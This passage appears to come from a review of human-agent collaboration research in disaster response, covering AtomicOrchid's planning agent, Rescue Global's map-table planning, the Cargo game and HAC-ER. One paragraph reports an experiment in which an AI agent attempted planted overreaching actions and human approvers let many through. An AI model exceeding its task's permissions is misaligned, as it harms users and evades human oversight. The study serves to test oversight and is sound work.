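Fischer and colleagues suggest several changes to the screen. When someone edits a plan, the agent could simulate the new version and warn of likely dangers before HQ sends it. It could also show the reasoning behind its own plans, as long as this did not overwhelm the operator. HQ and the agent could show each other what they intended to do later. The agent already looked several tasks ahead but displayed only the next one, and HQ had to remember its own idea of target 36.

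The warning is the most promising of these, because the operator who called the plan stupid would have received it when it mattered. Showing the reasoning might also have helped that operator. It is less likely to help with complacency, since someone who approves a plan without reading it may skip the reasons too, or read them and find them convincing.

More recent work on AI assistants gives some support to this worry. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an assistant built on a large language model for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, in a simulated environment. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. Half of the experimental conditions let participants edit the plan, and half let them approve or correct each action, so some could do both and others neither. Three of the six plans contained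 mistakes.

Taking part helped people repair flawed plans and correct errors in carrying them out. But it did not make them better at judging which plans and results to trust because, according to He and colleagues, the plans looked plausible even when they were wrong. Taking part also required more mental effort, made participants less confident in their decisions, and on some tasks made the assistant's plan worse. AtomicOrchid's operators had made the same kinds of mistake, approving plans that needed changing and changing one that might have been better left alone.

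The rate at which approval caught errors in AtomicOrchid cannot be calculated, because nobody knew which of the 45 proposals were bad. It can be measured in experiments where researchers plant the errors. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes one in which an AI agent tried to do things that went beyond its task. Participants who had to approve its actions as it worked let through 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw in permission prompts, or 40%. Another group, who had written rules for the agent beforehand, approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions that still appeared in prompts, or 67%. This exploratory analysis suggests that people who have already set some limits may look less carefully at what comes up afterwards. The first group stopped most of the overreaching actions they saw, but they still let through too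 many for approval to be a good final safeguard.

One possible remedy is to make people think about a plan before they can approve it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, with 214 people and five writing tasks. Each task came with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it, and three of the five plans each contained one planted error. Some participants only had to click "Proceed". Others first had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan, say what would happen if an important step failed or changed, or do both.

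People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than people who answered the what-if question (p = .008), but neither group differed significantly from those who just clicked "Proceed". In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the "Proceed" group. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions prompt, but their results give little reason to expect that operators would catch more errors with it than with a plain button. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, so asking operators which design they prefer may not identify the most effective one.

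Studies with online participants may exaggerate how much people over-rely on automated advice, because these participants have little reason to care whether a plan is right. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies in which people relied too much on automated advice and four in which they did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their normal work. An experienced emergency coordinator might therefore check the agent's plans more carefully than AtomicOrchid's operators sometimes did.

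## Professional responders and related studies

*Building a Birds Eye View* (2015), by Fischer, Reeves and colleagues, describes how experienced coordinators at Rescue Global, the charity that advised ORCHID on disasters, planned a mission during a training exercise. No planning agent took part, but the study gives a good idea of the information such an agent would have had to work with.

### How Rescue Global planned a mission

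The charity scouts disaster areas and carries out search and rescue. It had a core staff of about 20, many of them former soldiers or emergency workers. Thirteen people went to Angel Thunder, a yearly two-week search-and-rescue exercise mostly for US agencies. Fischer and colleagues accompanied them, took notes, recorded video, and discussed the analysis with the charity about two months later.

They focused on one three-day operation. In its scenario, hostile forces threatened a town of about 3,000 people, and the international community wanted to evacuate everyone by air from a disused airport. Rescue Global first had to scout the roads, camp sites, water sources and alternative landing sites. A small group planned this from one room, and field teams called Pathfinders went out on the third day.

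The planners worked around the "bird table", a large table with a paper map on it, and drew on transparent acetate sheets laid over the map. One sheet showed roads, rivers, wells and other relevant features, and another showed the places worth scouting.

The acetate showed only a summary of what people knew. Andy, a pilot, spent part of the first day looking for landing sites on Google Earth. He found a strip three and a half miles away that was too narrow for a large transport aircraft but usable for a small one. He emailed the details to the incident commander, and the team copied the landing sites onto the acetate. Anyone who wanted to know which aircraft could land there had to ask Andy or find his document.

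Still, people who had missed the planning could catch up quickly. Fred, the commanding officer, was showing a visitor round while his team drew the first sheet, but when he came back he explained the whole mission by pointing at the map.

On the third day Clive, the information manager, tracked the Pathfinders on a laptop and copied their position onto the acetate, with the time and the name of the tracking software beside it. He said that if the connection failed, the team could still estimate where the Pathfinders were, though less reliably as time passed.

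### A reservoir that might not exist

The team marked a reservoir on the paper map as a possible water supply. Andy then looked at satellite images and found that it was "a forest now". On the second day Bill, a Pathfinder, wanted to cross the reservoir out. Andy and Dom, the incident commander, preferred to leave it as a "point of note" for the senior officers, partly because Dom hoped the error would help the team get better mapping software.

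At the briefing the next day, Dom told the senior officers that the reservoir was just a field. Eric, who was training the team, suggested sending someone to check. Dom objected that they already knew from Google Earth. Fred answered that in a real operation they might have no internet connection, and Eric added that Google Earth changes too. Dom then started to say what they knew about a well nearby, but corrected himself: "Well we don't know but there might be." The senior officers decided to have the Pathfinders check the reservoir and, if it was dry, try the well.

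Fred later told the researchers that information from any source was "all bollocks until we've gone out and looked at it". Even a good map shows the place as it was before the disaster. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the team deliberately left the conflict unresolved until somebody had to act on it, and that software for such teams should allow this.

The exercise may have exaggerated this caution. Sending a team to scout risks little in training and gives people practice, and Fred also remarked that the reservoir was "a nice location". In a real evacuation, he might have hesitated to send a team to a site that satellite images had apparently ruled out. But his reason for checking is stronger in a real disaster, because the ground may have changed overnight.

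### Consequences for the planning agent

AtomicOrchid's planning agent allowed for uncertainty about the future but assumed the current situation was known. To use it in Rescue Global's exercise, someone would have had to enter the reservoir as either water or a field, a decision Dom's team put off.

Such a planner would also have no reason to propose a scouting trip. If it already has the facts, going to look changes nothing except where the scouts are, and every action costs a little. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that there is a 20% chance that the reservoir holds water. A camp there is worth 10 if it does and −10 if it does not, while a camp at the well is certain to be worth 4. Choosing the reservoir without checking is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6 on average, so the well is better. Sending scouts first, at a cost of 1, gives 10 one time in five and 4 otherwise:

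0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 − 1 = 4.2

The trip is barely worth making, although the satellite image is probably right. It stops being worthwhile if the chance of water falls below one in six.

Some planners can make this calculation because they keep a probability for each possible state of the world, but this makes an already enormous problem much harder to solve. A person could more simply add the scouting trip as a target and let the agent choose who goes. HQ never needed to do this in AtomicOrchid because every target on the map was real. Even there, the agent sometimes had the wrong information about players. For example, it underestimated how fast they could run or treated a busy pair as free.

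### The Augmented Bird Table

Fischer and colleagues drew four design principles from the exercise, one for each kind of uncertainty they had seen, and proposed a device based on those principles.

| What may be uncertain | Principle | Proposed solution |
|---|---|---|
| Power, transport and other infrastructure | Equipment should work anywhere | Use only a camera, a projector and a light computer |
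| Which maps and local resources are available | Support for analysis should be flexible | Project onto any paper map |
| Whether equipment keeps working | A failure should leave the old method intact | Let planners carry on drawing on acetate |
| Whether information is correct | People should be able to see who added it and why | Link each point of note to its source and author |

The camera would read the marks on the acetate, and the computer would convert them into map coordinates. It could then work out routes and distances, keep a record for later audits, and project the field teams' live positions onto the paper. Existing touch-screen tables did some of this, but they were too bulky for a team that might have to parachute in with its equipment.

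Rescue Global's staff chose this prototype from the ideas the researchers showed them. With it, the people round the table would still use the map and acetate, argue about the reservoir and make the decisions. A planning agent could use the same map data, but would still need a way to represent a point of note.

### Spoken instructions in a street game

Moran, Pantidi and colleagues, including Fischer, had already studied how groups respond to orders from a program (*Team Reactions to Voiced Agent Instructions in a Pervasive Game*, 2013). The 112 participants were festival-goers who each paid £15 to play a game called Cargo in a British city centre.

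Teams of six to eight had an hour to collect credits from 14 stations in places such as pubs, cafes and bookshops, and to help one member escape the game's police. Some stations were "dead" and wiped out a player's credits. A rule-based program called the Instructor phoned players and told them in a synthetic voice which station to visit next. It never sent anyone to a dead station, but the players had no way of knowing this. The game's rules described the calls only as useful information that was vital to success or failure. If a player went to a different station, the Instructor phoned and asked, "Do you not trust me?"

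The Instructor made 1,310 calls over two sessions, or about one every five minutes to each player. The researchers followed and filmed four teams. Many players did not trust the calls. Some wanted to ignore every call because the calls seemed designed to split the team up. One team considered staying away from the finish in case the message that the game had ended was a trick. Another player misheard a call and thought the team had lost all its points, then saw that it had not and decided the system was lying.

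Others worried about disobeying. Some went with their team to a station they had not been told to visit but did not check in, to avoid another reproachful call. As a small experiment, one team had one player follow every instruction while the others ignored them.

Moran and colleagues conclude that a program has to give reliable instructions and also convince people that they are reliable. They also found several practical reasons why players ignored the Instructor, and these closely match the AtomicOrchid results. Players were less likely to go to distant stations, to act on calls that came while they were running, or to follow instructions that would split up the team. Teammates were often sent to different destinations and had to choose between obeying and staying together. AtomicOrchid's players faced the same choice when only one partner received a new task.

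The agent sometimes annoyed or confused AtomicOrchid's players, but the published cases give little sign that they thought it was deceiving them. Cargo's police, dead stations and secret identities could easily suggest deception, so the mistrust in that game may have more to do with its design than with taking orders from software. The advice about visible reliability probably still applies to AtomicOrchid, where a responder could lose a task without seeing why.

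Cargo's players could not reply to the Instructor, whereas AtomicOrchid's could press accept or reject. Moran and colleagues had warned that players who ignore an instruction are not always refusing it, but even with these buttons, AtomicOrchid's players still completed several tasks without pressing either. Moran and colleagues do not report how often players followed the Instructor overall, so the two games cannot be compared on compliance. They call the study an initial exploration and did not intend its findings to generalise.

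### HAC-ER, the larger disaster system

ORCHID's researchers designed HAC-ER for situations like those Rescue Global faced, in which information is incomplete and changing. Ramchurn and colleagues describe the system in *A Disaster Response System Based on Human-Agent Collectives* (2016), using a scenario based on the Haiti earthquake. People in the disaster area send in reports, which a program called the CrowdScanner combines into possible targets. Drone operators check the targets and label them, for example as injured people or damaged infrastructure. The planning agent assigns responders, and a commander approves or edits the assignments.

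The system also records where every piece of information came from. In one example, the CrowdScanner combined several reports into a target, and a drone commander checked it and labelled it as infrastructure damage. The planning agent used it in a plan, which a medic and a transporter accepted. Anyone could trace that plan back to the original reports. If one of those reports turned out to be false, the system could find every plan that depended on it and warn the people involved.

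Clive did a small part of this by hand when he wrote the name of the tracking software on the acetate. The record would have helped less with the reservoir, because it is most useful once somebody has found a mistake, and Dom's team had to decide what to do while they were still unsure. A list of sources also does not give the planner a probability that a target is real.

ORCHID tested HAC-ER's planning component in the AtomicOrchid sessions with and without HQ approval. Ramchurn and colleagues count 40 participants over the four sessions, including the Nottingham researchers who ran HQ. Most were students, and some were university staff. Because the targets were virtual, the trials did not test how well the planner worked when the public sent false reports or drone operators made mistakes. ORCHID tested people's understanding of information records separately, in an online game with more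 than 300 players. According to ORCHID's final report, players said in interviews that they found the records intuitive but had some concerns about privacy.

The HAC-ER paper also makes it harder to attribute the better results in the in-the-loop version to HQ's approval. It confirms that the in-the-loop sessions used the two-pass planner and the earlier ones did not. The phone app it describes also discouraged rejections by showing anyone who pressed reject the task's deadline and requiring them to confirm. The planner and this prompt may have contributed as much as HQ to the fall from 11 rejections to one.

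Ramchurn and colleagues, however, give all four sessions 20 targets, while the earlier papers give the on-the-loop sessions 16. With 20, the on-the-loop players would have rescued 23 of 40 targets, or 58%, compared with 70% when HQ approved the plans. Sixteen is more likely to be correct, because the same passage says there were four targets of each of four types.

### What happened with Rescue Global

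The researchers had hoped to try the planning agent with Rescue Global's experts at Angel Thunder. They probably did not do so before the project ended, since ORCHID's final report describes its work at the 2014 exercise as ethnographic research.

Rescue Global's responders discussed the design in a workshop and supported having the agent handle routine assignments while a person confirms or changes them. They also wanted HQ to review information from the field, the drones and the public before anyone sent out assignments based on it. AtomicOrchid's HQ checked only the assignments, because the information behind them came from the game. The responders' approval is useful evidence, but much weaker than a trial in which they had to follow or overrule the agent's instructions.

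The charity's later work with ORCHID mostly involved gathering and displaying information. The team built the Augmented Bird Table and, according to ORCHID, tried it in a real-world setting and made it the core of a follow-on project. The researchers planned to add AtomicOrchid's methods for forming teams. After the Nepal earthquake in April 2015, they also supplied Rescue Global with software that analysed information from online volunteers. The final report presents these as successes but gives no measurements of their effect on the charity's decisions.

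ORCHID also released AtomicOrchid so that other researchers could test different planners and ways of dividing control. The team designed a program to summarise game events for players deciding whether to accept an assignment. This might have helped people like KD, whose tasks changed without explanation.

A university submitted Ramchurn and colleagues' AtomicOrchid paper to the UK's 2021 national research assessment. The university wrote that the paper's lessons had informed Rescue Global's work, but did not say which lessons or what the charity had changed.
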